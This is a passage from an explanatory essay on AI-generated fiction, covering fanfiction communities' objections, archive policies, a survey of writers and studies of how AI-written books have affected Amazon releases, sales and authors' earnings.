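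Fans also object to AI fiction for reasons other than loneliness. Minkel's main complaint is that people who use AI "outsource" the act of being a fan by letting the chatbot do the writing. For her, the pleasure of fanfiction lies in thinking about the characters and writing the story, with "no reader to satisfy but ourselves", which a fan could also do alone.

Fan archives disagree about whether to accept AI-made fanfiction. AO3's parent organisation decided in May 2023 that it is "within our mandate to preserve", according to *AI generated*, a page on the fan-run encyclopedia Fanlore. The Silmarillion Writers' Guild, an archive for fans of J.R.R. Tolkien, banned it. In *Fandom Draws the Line*, Felagund and Grundy explain that companies train their models on fans' work without permission and profit from it, while fans have always insisted on keeping fanfiction non-commercial. This objection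 applies no matter how many people read AI stories.

Some fans mind less. Lee and Joseph cite research in which some authors were open to AI adapting their finished stories for individual readers, if this made the readers enjoy them more. They also suggest that fan communities could survive AI-assisted writing as long as it still moves people, because fans become close by telling each other how a story made them feel.

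The exchange between writer and reader depends on the comments being real. Fanfiction authors told Columbia News Service that AI-written comments are damaging their relationship with readers (*Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections*, 2025). One of them, Rose Ding, posted a short birthday story for a favourite character after a year away from AO3. She nervously refreshed the page until the first comment appeared. Although the story was short, the comment criticised "the last few chapters".

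The largest collection of such complaints is *Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* (Mizrach, 2026). It gathered 5,202 responses through social media for Ellipsus, a company that markets itself to writers as free of AI. People who dislike AI were therefore much more likely to see and answer the survey, so its percentages can't represent writers or readers in general.

Nearly half of the respondents worried that someone would mistake their work for AI. Some had simplified their vocabulary or added deliberate errors to look human. Several had stopped posting, or shared stories only with friends, because they feared accusations or didn't want companies to train on their work. One had planned to start posting again in 2022, until generative AI arrived and "that idea died".

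One reader described enjoying a "wonderful story" and then finding a note at the end that AI had written it. "The disappointment is gut wrenching", the reader wrote. The story itself hadn't changed, so this reaction is good evidence for Chiang's claim that people value art partly for where it came from. It also shows that the text alone was enough for this reader until they read the note.

### Has AI fiction hurt published books?

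The first large study of the question, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, came out in January 2026. Its current version reports that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. According to NBER's summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, Amazon's ebook releases rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000. By 2025, more than half of new releases contained AI text.

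Readers used books made with AI less and rated them lower. Most of the gap in use arose because writers whose books would have found few readers anyway were more likely to use AI. Writers who were already active before the AI boom began releasing more books, while their output of books without AI held steady.

The economists also estimated how the huge increase in the number of books affected consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They used a model of how readers choose between similar books. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), put the gain from AI books at 7% in 2025. The current abstract says only that the gain was modest.

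Authors may have done worse. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of the sales. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies. None of the books came with a disclosure about AI text, so buyers couldn't easily tell which ones contained it.

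Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the new books dilute the market. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it started with almost no titles and grew as more came out. If novels typically earn most of their money soon after release, the number of titles selling would grow faster than revenue even without AI, because older books would still sell an occasional copy.

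A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers measured what each book earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Earnings per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, they fell in seven, so weak AI titles don't fully explain the decline.

The exception was the combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, where earnings for books without AI text rose by 35%. AI reached those genres last and had the smallest presence there, which fits the dilution theory. But fantasy may also have become more popular for other reasons, and the study can't rule that out because many things in the market were changing at once.

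The two studies don't contradict each other. Established authors can keep writing as much as before and earn less for each book.

Neither study measures private reading. People published all of these novels for strangers to buy, usually in the hope of making a profit, unlike a story that one person requests from a chatbot and reads alone. Those private stories don't appear in Amazon's figures, except perhaps as lost sales. Falling earnings per book could mean that more titles are competing for the same readers or that some readers have left for chatbots, and sales records can't distinguish between the two.

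To find out whether chatbot stories replace reading other people's work, researchers would need to track both in the same people. Volunteers could donate their Kindle, AO3 and chatbot histories, starting from before they first asked a chatbot for a story. If their other reading stayed the same, the chatbot stories probably replaced something else, such as television.
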